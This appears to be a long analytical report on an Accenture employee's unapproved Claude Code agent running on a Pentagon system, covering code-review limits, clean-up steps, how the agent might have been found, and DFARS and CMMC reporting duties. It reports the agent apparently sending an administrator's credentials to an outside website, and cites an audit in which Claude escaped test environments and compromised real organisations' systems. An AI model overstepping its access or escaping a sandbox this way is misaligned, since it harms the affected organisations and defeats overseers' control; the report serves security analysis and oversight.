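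A deliberate backdoor need not contain any such mistake. For example, a line of code might give an account called "backup-service" access to every file. That could be the program's normal way to make backups, or an attacker could have added the line and have the account's password. The line can be identical in both cases, and the scanner has no information about whom the owners meant to let in. Williams told WIRED that tests for vulnerabilities may not recognise an intentional backdoor.

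| Problem in the code | Would static analysis find it? |
|---|---|
| A stranger's input reaches a database command unchecked | Usually |
| A password written into the code | Often, if it looks like a password |
| An outdated code library with a known flaw | Only with an added check of the libraries |
| A calculation that gives the wrong user access | Seldom |
| An extra account that an attacker added on purpose | Seldom, if it resembles a normal account |
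| Code that changes its behaviour on another network | Seldom |

The scanners would therefore stop an attacker who left a password in plain sight, but to stop a more careful one, the Pentagon depends on human reviewers who know what the program should do.

Williams thinks it is almost impossible to know where an AI agent's code came from or what reasoning led to it, 商傳媒 reports. If a colleague wrote the code, those reviewers could ask why a line is there. The agent's transcript might also show the reason, but in this case it would be on the employee's machine or at Anthropic.

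The article compares the case with Microsoft's "digital escorts", which became public in 2025. These were Americans with security clearances who supervised engineers in China working on federal systems, and they often lacked the skill to judge the code. The similarity is limited, since the Accenture employee was presumably a competent programmer. But two months of an agent's output is a lot to read, and it isn't known how much the employee read.

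### Flaws in AI-written code

The code the agent wrote may contain security flaws even if no attacker touched it. Williams told WIRED that much of the code used to train language models is vulnerable, so the models repeat its mistakes. Tests from 2025 support this general concern.

The security company Veracode's *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks, each with a safe and an unsafe solution. A static analysis tool checked the results. The models wrote code with a known type of flaw in 45% of cases. They did worst in Java, with flaws in over 70% of cases, and larger models were not much better than small ones. Veracode sells code-checking tools and chose tasks that invite errors, so the share of flawed code in everyday work should be lower.

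Coding agents have also done poorly. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 200 requests for new features from real open-source projects. With Claude Sonnet 4, an agent produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but only 10.5% of its solutions were also secure. The researchers had picked requests that human programmers had once answered with vulnerable code, so the result does not show that the agent was worse than people. Still, much of the agent's code passed its functional tests and was unsafe, which is a problem for a developer who accepts an agent's work because the tests pass.

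In December 2025, the code-review company CodeRabbit examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects. Changes written with AI had, on average, about 1.6 times as many security problems as those written by people alone. This is only moderate evidence, because CodeRabbit counted the problems with its own AI reviewer and developers may use AI for different kinds of changes.

The models in these tests are older than those available in 2026, which program much better, so the error rate for the agent in the Accenture case may have been far lower. But an agent can write so much code in two months that even a low error rate would very likely leave some flaws. How serious any flaws were depends on what the code was for.

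### What a clean-up would need

It is unclear what the reported patch covered. The owners might have blocked the employee's login, closed a gap in the system or done a thorough repair. A full clean-up would involve at least the following steps, in this order.

1. Copy the evidence. The investigators would save the logs, the agent's transcripts and images of the servers before changing anything, as the contract rules also require of the contractor. They would ask Anthropic and the website to preserve their records too, since an early request to delete the data could destroy the best account of what the agent did.
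2. Replace the credentials. A new password for the employee is not enough. The owners would end all open sessions, cancel every key and token that the agent could have read, and then check that the old ones no longer work. Cline left out that last check.
3. Search the logs. The main question is whether anyone used the credentials between the transfer and their replacement, perhaps from an unfamiliar address. Analysts would also look for new accounts or keys that an intruder might have created, and for other developers who had used the same website.
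4. Review the commits. Someone who knows the software would read every change saved under the employee's name during the run. Old versions need attention as well. A password stays in a repository's history after a developer deletes it from the current file.
5. Rebuild the servers. It is safer to delete the agent's servers and create new ones from reviewed instructions than to repair them, because an intruder can hide in a repaired server. If the agent wrote the instructions, they need a review first.
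6. Trace the code. The owners would compare the reviewed commits with the records of transfers to SIPRNet and JWICS. If any of the code had crossed, staff there would have to repeat the review on their side.

After preserving the evidence, the owners could ask both companies to delete what they had received. Anthropic has published time frames for deletion. The website may have its own, but the Pentagon would largely have to trust that it had deleted the data. The owners can't withdraw the map, so they would have to monitor the systems on it more closely, at least until the layout changes.

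The work would probably take weeks, mainly because of the code review. It would be much quicker if the agent had marked its commits and the transcripts from both months had survived.

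## How the agent was found

Nobody has publicly said who or what found the agent, how, or when. The coverage says only that the agent ran for about two months before somebody identified it and fixed the vulnerability. Antipov's article of 2 November 2026, the latest detailed retelling, adds nothing about the discovery. Sources told WIRED that Accenture staff did not at first treat the matter as serious or urgent, which is one of the few clues to where the agent was found.

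### What the wording leaves open

Bot Mutiny reports that the discovery led to the vulnerability being "patched", while Antipov writes only that somebody found the access and removed the problem. A patch is normally a change to faulty software, and an employee handing over a login is not a software fault. If WIRED chose the word carefully, whoever found the access may also have found a technical gap, such as a login route that accepted a copied key without the card. But people use the word loosely, and Antipov's account doesn't require such a gap.

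The retellings all put the discovery at the end of the two months, which suggests that someone disconnected the agent soon after it was found. If staff saw no urgency, however, they could have known about it for days or weeks of that period before disconnecting it.

Someone may have discovered separately that the agent had apparently sent out credentials. A colleague could notice the agent from its commits, but an investigator would need the agent's transcript, a log of outgoing traffic or a message from the website to learn of the transfer. WIRED's use of "appears" suggests that the evidence for the transfer was indirect.

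If the staff knew only that a colleague had used an unapproved tool to write code, their reported reaction was a fairly ordinary misjudgement. It would be much harder to excuse if they already knew that an administrator's login had gone to an outside website. 凤凰网, which repeats the claim about their reaction in the most detail, does not specify what they knew at the time.

To arrive at the figure of two months, somebody must have worked out roughly when the run began, perhaps from the repository or a login record, or by asking the employee. If the figure is right, at least one record or witness was available after the discovery.

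The reported two-month run doesn't establish how long the credentials were exposed. The exposure began with the transfer, which could have happened on any day of the run, and ended when the owners replaced the credentials. It could have lasted a day, or more than two months if the owners disconnected the agent before replacing the credentials.

### The usual routes to a discovery

Organisations usually learn of such a problem from an automated alert, an audit, a colleague's report or an outside notice. Each would support a different conclusion about the controls on the Pentagon system.

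An automated alert would mean that the monitoring eventually worked, but something must have changed to set it off, because the agent had been doing much the same work for two months. The system's operators might have added a rule against connections to Anthropic while the department was removing the company's products, or the agent might have done something new, such as contacting the third-party website. If the transfer set off the alert, the owners may have learned of the leak within hours, and the credentials would have been exposed for much less than two months.

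If an audit found the agent, that would mean the records were adequate but nobody had looked at them in time. How long the agent ran would then depend mostly on when the next audit was due. If a team reviews administrator accounts every three months and an employee connects an agent on a random day between two reviews, the agent would run for a month and a half on average before the next review, and for two months or longer in a third of cases. A two-month delay would therefore be unremarkable under quarterly reviews, even if the reviewers did their work perfectly.

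The removal of Anthropic's products could also have prompted a special search. Contractors had to certify that they had stopped using the products, and a company that took this seriously would have looked for Claude Code on its employees' machines. The timing fits, since the events happened "earlier this year", but no source says the agent was found this way.

*When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post by the security company Sophos, describes an audit Anthropic ran of its own tests. After OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By reading the transcripts, it found three incidents, the earliest from April 2026, in which Claude had left the test environment and compromised the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic then contacted the victims.

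With three incidents in 141,006 runs, a reviewer who read a thousand runs chosen at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them, so spot checks are a poor way to find events this rare. Anthropic also had every transcript available, unlike the Pentagon and Accenture.

A colleague's report would suggest that the technical controls had missed the agent. Someone reviewing the code might have noticed that Claude was named as co-author, or asked how the employee was getting so much done. The employee might also have told a manager, for example after hearing of the ban on Anthropic's products. Such reports are welcome, but an organisation can't rely on them, because they depend on who happens to be looking and whether people feel free to speak.

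Discovery by an outsider would be the most worrying possibility, because it would mean that both the controls and the colleagues had missed the agent. Organisations often learn of intrusions this way. In *M-Trends 2025*, the security firm Mandiant reported that 57% of the organisations whose intrusions it investigated in 2024 had first learned of them from someone else. Sometimes the attacker tells them. In September 2026, ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* mentioned a separate case in which hackers threatened to publish the personal details of FBI employees.

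In the Accenture case, the notice could have come from the third-party website's staff, if they found Pentagon passwords in their data, or from a researcher who found them there. Anthropic could also have sent it, but only if it had checked whether any of its customers were connecting from military network addresses, and nothing in the coverage suggests that it did.

A colleague, a manager or an Accenture review is somewhat more likely to have found the agent than a Pentagon alert. The sources describe how Accenture's staff reacted and say the company did not at first tell the government. If the Pentagon's own monitoring had found the agent, at least part of the government would already have known. This inference is far from certain. Accenture may have been running some of the system's monitoring for the department, in which case a Pentagon alert could have gone to Accenture's staff first.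 One Pentagon office might also have known of the agent while the office that should have received a report did not.

### The breach at the Defense Manpower Data Center

The public knows much more about another discovery in the same department that year. The Defense Manpower Data Center (DMDC) keeps the Pentagon's personnel records, more than 60 million of them according to ABC News, on troops, civilian employees, contractors, retirees and family members. Between October 2025 and July 2026, a small number of unauthorised users got into some of its files.

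Markovic (2026), in *Pentagon breach exposes personal data of more than 3 million people*, quotes the letters that DMDC sent to the people affected. They give the order of events:

1. On 16 July 2026, DMDC discovered a vulnerability in a file-sharing system that let people without permission open files.
2. It then analysed past activity on the system.
3. The analysis showed that outsiders had been using the vulnerability since October 2025. The files they opened were on a server that held personal data without encryption.

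The breach affected 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died. The files contained Social Security numbers with names, birth dates, contact details and, for some people, military jobs. A defense official told ABC News that DMDC fixed the vulnerability immediately after finding it.

DMDC found the vulnerability before it found the intruders. Nobody noticed them for eight and a half to nine and a half months, depending on which day in October their access began. Even in this case, the letters don't explain how DMDC found the vulnerability. The discovery would be a modest success for the department's controls if it came from a routine scan, but not if it came from a stranger's tip.

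The start date of October 2025 is also safest to read as the earliest access DMDC could find. Investigators can trace an intrusion back only as far as their logs go, and older logs may no longer have been kept, though DMDC has not indicated that this happened here.

The DMDC case shows that unauthorised activity on a Pentagon system could last much longer than two months in 2026. *Pentagon personnel breach — undetected for months — renews cyber standard scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the case to a wider debate about the government's security standards. On its face, the DMDC failure looks worse than the Accenture one, because the DMDC users had no right to be on the system, while the agent reportedly had a valid login. But a flaw in a file-sharing system can let an outsider open files much as an ordinary user does, and the log entries may then look harmless too.

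The public probably has exact dates for DMDC mainly because personal data was involved. An agency that loses Social Security numbers has to write to the people affected. Sending three million letters is hard to keep secret, and some recipients posted theirs online. The reported leak in the Accenture case included no such records, so there may have been nobody to notify. Even with DMDC, the first press reports came in late September, about ten weeks after the discovery.

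DMDC has seen no sign that anyone misused the data, but it has not disclosed who opened the files or whether they copied them. Cluley points out in *Pentagon personnel database breach exposes personal data of millions* that a lack of evidence does not rule out misuse. The same caution applies to the credentials in the Accenture case, where less is known about what anyone has checked.

### The ChatGPT uploads at CISA

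An incident at the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA is closer to the Accenture case in one respect, because an authorised user sent government material to a commercial AI service. At CISA, automated alerts reportedly did go off.

Politico reported in January 2026 that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. It cited four officials of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. None of the documents was classified, but some were marked "for official use only". The department blocked ChatGPT for most of its employees at the time, but Gottumukkala had asked for and received special permission to use it.

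According to the officials, CISA's security sensors flagged the uploads in August 2025, with several warnings in the first week. Senior officials then reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm. Politico could not establish what they concluded.

A CISA spokeswoman confirmed that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT. She said that he had permission to use it with departmental controls in place, and that the use was short and limited. She also said he had last used it in mid-July 2025, which doesn't fit easily with warnings in August. One of the dates may be wrong, or the sensors may have flagged the files a couple of weeks after the uploads. The claim that there were alerts comes from anonymous officials, as does most of the Accenture story.

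Alerts of this kind usually come from data loss prevention software, which searches data leaving a network for patterns such as a Social Security number or a standard marking. A contract with "for official use only" at the top of each page is easy to match, but much of what a coding agent sends is harder to recognise. Source code and error messages seldom carry a marking, and a password can be almost any string of characters. However, some access keys begin with a fixed sequence of letters, and documents containing CUI should be marked, so the software could have caught part of the agent's traffic if that traffic passed through it unencrypted.

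CISA had also decided in advance who could use ChatGPT. Its staff knew who was using it, so an alert led them to a named user with a known exception. An analyst who saw traffic from an unapproved Claude account would first have had to work out what the traffic was.

Even at CISA, the alerts reportedly warned officials about the uploads but did not stop the documents from leaving. One warning was evidently not enough, since there were several. The alerts did give the agency a chance to review the damage early. If the Pentagon system had produced similar alerts in the agent's first week, and someone had acted on them, the agent would have run for much less than two months.

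### How two months compares with other cases

Security companies publish figures every year on how long problems go undetected. The figures vary widely because they measure different things. In the table, Mandiant's figure comes from *M-Trends 2025*, IBM's from its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, and that of the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, from its 2025 study of insider incidents.

| Figure | Length | When the clock starts | When it stops |
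|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, median for 2024 | 11 days | The first evidence of an intruder | Somebody detects the intruder |
| IBM, average | 181 days | The breach begins | The organisation identifies it |
| Ponemon, average for insider incidents | 81 days | The incident | The organisation has contained it |
| DMDC | About 9 months | The first known access | DMDC finds the vulnerability |
| Accenture case, as reported | About 2 months | The employee connects the agent | Somebody identifies the agent |

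Two months is more than five times Mandiant's figure, which makes the discovery look slow, but about a third of IBM's, which makes it look fairly quick.

Part of the gap comes from the difference between a median and an average. If nine intrusions lasted 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 20, 60 and 400 days, the median, or middle value, would be 11 days. The average would be 58 days because the 400-day intrusion raises it. The 60-day intrusion would be close to the average but longer than seven of the other eight.

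The two companies also study different events. Mandiant counts intrusions that its own staff investigated, including ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. The criminals have to announce themselves to get paid, so such cases end quickly. Mandiant's median was 5 days when the attackers told the victim, 10 days when the organisation found the intruder itself, and 26 days when another outside party raised the alarm. IBM's figure comes from interviews at about 600 organisations that had lost data, and leaves out intrusions that defenders stopped before any data was lost.

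Ponemon's category seems closest to the Accenture case, because it covers employees and contractors, including those who were merely careless. But Ponemon measures the time to contain an incident, which includes the work after discovery, and that work can take very long. Cluley recalls that the Pentagon took 14 months to clean up after somebody plugged an infected USB stick into a laptop at an American base in the Middle East in 2008. Ponemon also combines careless employees with thieves and with outsiders who use stolen logins, and people probably notice some of these groups much sooner than others.

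An authorised user's tool doesn't fit well into any of the three. An intruder's probing and theft can set off alarms, while the agent reportedly did the employee's own work on the employee's own project. It is also unclear what counts as the break-in. The time to discovery could be measured from the day the employee connected the agent, which broke the rules but may have done no immediate damage, or from the day the credentials were apparently transferred. Measured from the transfer, discovery could have taken anywhere from hours to two months.

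A better comparison would be with other unapproved AI tools on work computers, but employers can count only the ones they find. An employee who connects a personal agent for a week and then disconnects it will probably never appear in any statistic, and neither will one whose agent is still running. It is therefore impossible to tell whether two months was unusually long for this kind of tool, or whether this agent was unusual mainly because it was found.

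## What the contract rules required, before and after discovery

Accenture's Pentagon contract probably required it to protect sensitive information on its own systems and to report cyber incidents there within 72 hours. It is less clear whether these duties covered the reported events, because the agent reportedly ran on a system that belonged to the Pentagon. That depends mostly on who operated the system and where the agent's local program ran, and neither is public. Other rules probably required someone to report the incident, though not necessarily within 72 hours.

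### The duty to protect information

The main rule is a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). DFARS is the Defense Department's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs federal purchasing. DFARS *Subpart 204.73* requires the clause in every contract except those solely for off-the-shelf products, so a Pentagon contract for Accenture's programming work should have contained it.

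The clause requires "adequate security" on every "covered contractor information system", meaning an unclassified system "owned, or operated by or for, a contractor" that handles covered defense information. Covered defense information is roughly the CUI that the Pentagon gives a contractor for the job, plus any CUI the contractor collects or creates while doing it.

On its own systems of this kind, a contractor must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 requirements for protecting CUI outside the government's systems. NIST published a third revision in 2024, but the Pentagon kept contractors on Revision 2 through an exception that ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* summarises. Several of the requirements bear directly on a personal AI agent:

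| Requirement | What the company must do | How a personal agent could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1.1 | Limit access to authorised users, their devices and programs acting for them | The agent acts for a user without approval |
| 3.1.20 | Control connections to outside systems | The agent sends files to Anthropic's servers |
| 3.4.8 | Block unauthorised software, or allow only approved software | The local program runs on a work laptop |
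| 3.4.9 | Control and monitor software that users install | The employee installs the agent alone |
| 3.13.6 | Block network traffic unless an exception allows it | The agent contacts whatever sites it needs |
| 3.14.7 | Identify unauthorised use of its systems | The agent works for weeks before anyone notices |

A company that met all six would have had a good chance of stopping, or at least noticing, Claude Code on its own computers. But SP 800-171 doesn't cover every system a contractor works on. If the contractor runs a system on the government's behalf, the clause refers to separate rules for cloud services or to requirements elsewhere in the contract. The Pentagon has to apply its own controls to the systems it runs.

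The clause also restricts outside cloud services on the contractor's own systems. A contractor that intends to use one for covered defense information must ensure that the provider meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's "Moderate" level and follows the clause's rules on incidents and evidence. The standard terms of a personal Claude account are very unlikely to include such commitments. But nobody has reported that Accenture as a company intended to use the account. If the employee acted alone, any failure by the company would be that it didn't prevent or notice the use.

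### What CMMC checks

CMMC (Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification) is the Pentagon's programme for checking that contractors meet its cybersecurity requirements. Level 1 covers basic protection of ordinary contract information. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and level 3 adds more for the most sensitive programmes. A contractor that keeps CUI on its systems normally needs at least level 2.

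The programme's first phase began in November 2025 and relied mainly on contractors assessing themselves. The second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required outside assessors to certify contractors that handle CUI. The Department of War suspended that phase on 13 July, as it announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). In a memo quoted in the law firm Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), CIO Kirsten Davies called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry quickly. Davies blamed high costs and a shortage of assessors.

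The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) then required contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts. They could still require a self-assessment at level 1 or 2.

In September the department was still working through contractors' comments, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports over 1,100 responses and 10,000 pages, with more than half of the respondents in favour of the pause. Most recently, in late October, a task force outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In early December 2026 the second phase therefore still appears to be on hold, while the self-assessments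 and the duties in DFARS 252.204-7012 continue.

The accuracy of a self-assessment depends on how well the company knows its own systems. In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors doubted their scores even as those scores reached a record high.

### Why an assessment may miss one employee's tool

An assessor reads the company's policies, interviews staff and tests some of the equipment. The company then receives a score of at most 110. A final level 2 result can last three years if a company official affirms every year that the company still complies.

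Inspecting a sample of laptops every few years works fairly well for things that seldom change, such as whether the disks are encrypted, but badly for something one person does for a few weeks. Suppose a company has 2,000 laptops, and an employee runs a personal agent on one of them for two months. An assessor comes once every three years, on a random date, and inspects 20 laptops. The visit has about a 1 in 18 chance of falling within the two months, and the assessor has a 1 in 100 chance of picking that laptop. The chance of both is about 1 in 1,800.

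The assessor is much more likely to find the weakness that made the agent possible than the agent itself. If the company's laptops run any program a user downloads, a test on almost any of them will show this. A failed assessment could therefore have warned of the problem, but a good score would not rule out an agent on somebody's machine.

An assessment of Accenture's computers also wouldn't have covered a system owned and run by the Pentagon, because CMMC applies only to contractors' unclassified systems. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how the Pentagon's system handled logins. SC Media reports that Davies wants the programme to depend less on checks at a single point in time. More continuous checks would be more likely to find unapproved tools, but still only on contractors' systems.

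### What counts as a cyber incident

DFARS 252.204-7012 defines a cyber incident broadly, as actions taken through computer networks that lead to a compromise or have an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or the information in it. A compromise is either a disclosure of information to unauthorised people or a breach of a system's security policy in which somebody may have disclosed, changed, destroyed, lost or copied something without authorisation, even by accident.

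The events that WIRED's sources describe would easily fit this definition. Sending an administrator's passwords to a third-party website has at least a potentially adverse effect on the system. Even without that, connecting an unapproved outside service to the system would very likely breach its security policy and may have sent information to Anthropic.

The definition doesn't require an attacker or proof that anyone misused the data. A possible disclosure is enough if somebody broke the security policy, so it wouldn't matter much that WIRED wrote only that the agent "appears" to have sent the credentials.

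### The 72 hours and the evidence

Once a contractor discovers an incident that the clause covers, it has several duties:

1. It must look for evidence that covered defense information was exposed, and identify the affected computers, servers, data and user accounts.
2. It must report the incident to the Defense Department through DIBnet, a web portal for defense companies, within 72 hours of discovery. To file the report, it needs a digital certificate approved by the department.
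3. If it finds and isolates malicious software, it must send a copy to the department's Cyber Crime Center.
4. It must preserve images of the affected systems and all relevant monitoring data for at least 90 days after the report, so that the department can decide whether it wants them.
5. If the department requests it, the contractor must give investigators access to further information or equipment.

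A subcontractor also reports directly to the department and passes the report's number up to the main contractor.

The 72 hours include weekends, so a contractor that discovers an incident at 4 p.m. on a Friday has until 4 p.m. on Monday to report it. Under the clause, a contractor that knows of an incident can't postpone the report until its own investigation ends.

The date of discovery is harder to determine because the clause doesn't define discovery. In a hypothetical case, a colleague notices on a Monday that a commit names Claude as co-author. On Thursday, the security team confirms that the agent has an administrator's login. The following Tuesday, an analyst finds that the agent has sent passwords to a website. The deadline could move by eight days depending on which of these events counts as discovery.

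Thursday is probably the most defensible choice, since by then the company knows of a potentially adverse effect on the system. The employee who connected the agent knew from the beginning, but if that counted as discovery by the company, the deadline would usually pass before anyone else heard of the problem. The reports about Accenture give no dates for any of these stages.

The rule on evidence has a similar gap. The 90 days start with the report, so a contractor that fails to report is never allowed to delete the evidence. But a company that doesn't regard an event as an incident has little reason to keep anything. The clause also doesn't bind Anthropic, which would still delete data on its ordinary schedule.

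### Whether DFARS 252.204-7012 applied

The reporting duty applies only if an incident affects a covered contractor information system, the covered defense information on such a system, or the contractor's ability to provide transport or logistics support that the government has designated as critical. This work does not sound like that kind of support.

One argument against a duty to report is that the system may not have belonged to Accenture. Accounts of the case call it a Pentagon system used by several intelligence agencies. If the department both owned and operated it, and no covered information was on Accenture's equipment, the clause would not require a report, however serious the leak.

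The clause's history supports this reading. The rule in the Federal Register (2015) carried out a law in which Congress required defense contractors with security clearances to report penetrations of their networks and information systems. The department later clarified the definition of a covered system, but the new wording in the Federal Register (2016) still referred to systems owned by a contractor or operated by or for one. An employee's own tool on the government's network is quite different from the attacks on contractors' systems that these rules were meant to cover.

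The argument for a duty is that a system "operated by or for" a contractor can include one the government owns. The clause provides for contractor systems that are part of a service or system run "on behalf of the Government". An Accenture employee with administrator rights could reportedly write code, save it and start servers there, so Accenture may have run at least part of the system. One employee's rights are weak evidence of this, because an agency can also give them to a contractor's programmer while its own staff run the system.

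The duty might also arise from the employee's computer. If the local part of Claude Code ran on an Accenture laptop that held covered defense information, the laptop was a covered system. Besides documents marked CUI, source code with a military or space application can count as covered defense information under the Department of War's class deviation, so a copy of the code on the laptop could be enough.

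The possible arrangements lead to different results:

| Arrangement | Would DFARS 252.204-7012 require a report within 72 hours? |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon ran the system, and Accenture's equipment held no covered information | No |
| Accenture ran the system for the Pentagon, and the system held covered information | Yes |
| The Pentagon ran the system, but the agent used an Accenture laptop that held covered information | Yes, if the incident affected the laptop or that information |
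| The Pentagon ran the system, and the agent used the employee's private laptop | Unclear, because the laptop may not count as one operated for the contractor |

If an intelligence agency outside the Defense Department paid for the work, the contract might have contained entirely different clauses.

Most of the coverage omits these conditions. Constantin writes that Defense Department staff and federal contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. 商傳媒 more accurately wrote on 2 November that the deadline depends on whether the incident affected the contractor's systems or defense information. It added that nobody has publicly established whether the rule applied or whether Accenture broke it.

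### The cloud-services clause

A different clause could apply because the agent reportedly started cloud servers. DFARS 252.239-7010, *Cloud Computing Services* (2023), covers contractors that use cloud computing to provide IT services under a contract. They must report all cyber incidents related to the cloud service they provide through the same portal, but the clause doesn't set a deadline in hours.

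The cloud clause also limits what a contractor may do with government data, which it defines as any information the government creates or obtains in its official business. This definition would cover a map of NIPRNet whether or not the map counts as CUI. The contractor may not disclose such data unless the contract authorises it, and must ensure its employees are under the same restriction.

The clause also covers "spillage", the transfer of classified information or CUI to a system not approved to hold it. Anthropic's commercial servers would be such a system. If Accenture discovered that the agent had sent them CUI, it would have to cooperate with the contracting officer to address the spillage under the agency's procedures, which in practice would require telling the government.

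But this clause may not apply to Accenture. The Pentagon may have bought the cloud service directly from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft and hired Accenture only to write software on it. In that case, the cloud company might be the one required to report incidents in the service, and Accenture's contract might contain nothing about cloud services.

If Accenture did provide the cloud service, both clauses could apply together. Accenture would then have had to report within 72 hours if the system also held covered defense information. That seems likely, since the system reportedly contained CUI.

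### Rules for systems the government runs

If the Pentagon ran the system, its own procedures would replace much of what the contract clauses require. DoDI 8500.01, the department's general cybersecurity instruction, requires individual users, including contractor staff with an account, to report security events to the system's security officer immediately. A colleague who used the same system and learned of the agent should therefore have told the security officer, even if Accenture itself did not have to report it under DFARS.

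The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2012 manual on incident handling has a category for authorised users who put a system at risk by breaking the rules, for example by connecting something they shouldn't. The reported events fit that category well. The department may have changed the categories since, but it has evidently long expected to treat such conduct as an incident even when nobody attacks the system.

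If the employee had a security clearance, the company may also have had to report the incident. Companies in the National Industrial Security Program, which governs contractors' access to classified information, must report adverse information about employees with clearances, and misuse of a computer system can qualify. Someone working for several intelligence agencies might well have a clearance, though no account mentions whether this employee did.

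DFARS 252.204-7012 leaves all such duties in force. Even if its 72-hour rule did not apply, Accenture and its staff might still have been legally required to report the agent.

### The June 2026 Federal Register document

The document WIRED cited for the 72-hour rule probably did not bind anyone at the time. According to Bot Mutiny, it was a Federal Register document from June 2026 on the FAR. It is very likely one of four proposals that the FAR Council, a group of agencies that write the purchasing rules, issued on 23 June. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, describes all four as proposed rules.

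One of them would require contractors across the whole government to protect CUI and report incidents involving it within 72 hours. Mayer Brown explains that the council chose this limit partly to match the existing defense clause. An earlier version from January 2025 proposed eight hours. Comments were open until 23 July, and the proposal gave no effective date.

WIRED's figure was right for many defense contractors, but the rule that sets it for them is DFARS 252.204-7012. WIRED's statement, as Bot Mutiny relays it, was also too broad because it included Defense Department employees and "any" cybersecurity incident. The FAR governs contracts, not the duties of civil servants or soldiers, and the proposal has its own definition of what contractors must report.

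That definition would have suited this case better than the current clause does. As Mayer Brown summarises it, a "CUI incident" includes unauthorised access to the information system that holds the CUI. The summary does not limit this to contractors' systems, so an unapproved agent's use of a borrowed login might count even on a Pentagon system. The contractor would also have to draw up a timeline of user activity and a list of the CUI that someone accessed or could have accessed. Both are among the main things missing from the public account.

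However, the FAR Council removed "suspected" incidents from the definition, so a company could argue that it only suspected an incident until its investigation ended.

A separate proposal, FAR Case 2021-017, would set much tighter deadlines, with a first report due within eight hours and updates every 72 hours. Companies bidding for contracts would also have to state that their earlier incident reports were current, accurate and complete. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, wrote in September that the government aimed to publish the final version that month but had not yet done so. Neither proposal can have been a term of Accenture's contract when the agent was connected, unless the final text took effect unusually quickly.

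### How both accounts could be true

The sources say Accenture did not at first tell the government, and the company says it met its obligations. On several readings, both statements can be true.

If the Pentagon ran the system and Accenture's equipment held no covered information, the company had no duty under DFARS 252.204-7012, and its lawyers could accurately say that it had met its contractual obligations. Individual users might still have had a duty to alert the system's security officer, but a colleague's failure to do so would not necessarily put the company in breach of contract.

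Accenture may also have reported later. The sources described only what the company did "initially", and the coverage leaves open what it did afterwards. If staff noticed the agent one week and the company discovered the leak the next, a report within 72 hours of that discovery could be on time and still look late to the staff who already knew about the agent. The cloud clause would give Accenture even more time, since it sets no deadline in hours.

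Another possibility is that the investigation found no reportable incident. It might have concluded, for instance, that the agent never had the access the sources describe. This fits less well with Bot Mutiny's report that Accenture, when WIRED pressed it, did not dispute that something one could call an incident had happened. But an event can be an incident in the ordinary sense without meeting the contract's conditions for a report.

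If somebody in the Pentagon already knew, Accenture may have stayed silent because it thought a formal report was unnecessary. But if DFARS 252.204-7012 applied, Accenture still had to report through the portal, because the clause makes no exception for incidents that an official has heard about.

The accounts conflict if either Accenture ran the system or the agent used an Accenture laptop with covered information on it, and the company let 72 hours pass without reporting the incident after it knew what had happened. The contract, the system's authorization (which should name its operator), and any report in the portal, with its date, could settle the question.

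On the public facts, some duty to tell the government seems likely if the sources are right about what the agent did. Matt Triner, who has experience in government IT work, was more certain. According to Bot Mutiny, he told WIRED that it was "absolutely one that would need to be reported", but the retellings don't specify which rule he had in mind. The case for a 72-hour deadline is weaker because it depends on an arrangement that nobody has described.

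### Why a contractor might stay silent

According to 凤凰网, Triner also told WIRED that companies hesitate to admit security incidents because they risk losing the contract. Triner added that the government wants contractors to deliver faster and more cheaply. Pressure to deliver faster may also tempt an employee to use an unapproved agent, though nobody has reported that it was the reason in this case.

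Accenture has a lot of federal business to lose, with contracts that 商傳媒 puts at over $3.5 billion, including almost $605 million from the Defense Department. In October 2026 the FBI removed an Accenture contractor after an intrusion that may have exposed sensitive information about its employees. DiMolfetta (2026), in *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*, reports that the bureau's cyber chief blamed the contractor for failing to apply an available fix. Nobody has confirmed any link between that case and the one on NIPRNet, but the removal shows how quickly an agency can act against someone it holds responsible.

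DFARS includes a rule meant to reduce this fear. Under *Subpart 204.73*, officials may not treat a reported incident, by itself, as proof that the contractor's security was inadequate. The contracting officer must consult the department component's cybersecurity staff before judging the contractor.

The protection is limited because officials can still consider the incident as part of an overall assessment. A report that an employee gave an administrator's login to an outside AI service would raise questions about the company's controls. The protection also does little to reassure a manager who has to tell a customer about the problem shortly before a contract is due for renewal.

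### The risk under the False Claims Act

A company that conceals poor security risks liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly makes false claims for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. In cybersecurity cases, the false claim is usually an invoice for work under a contract whose security requirements the company had not met. Often the company had also reported an inflated security score.

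Employees can bring such cases on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The lawsuits begin under seal, so the public may not learn of one for months or years.

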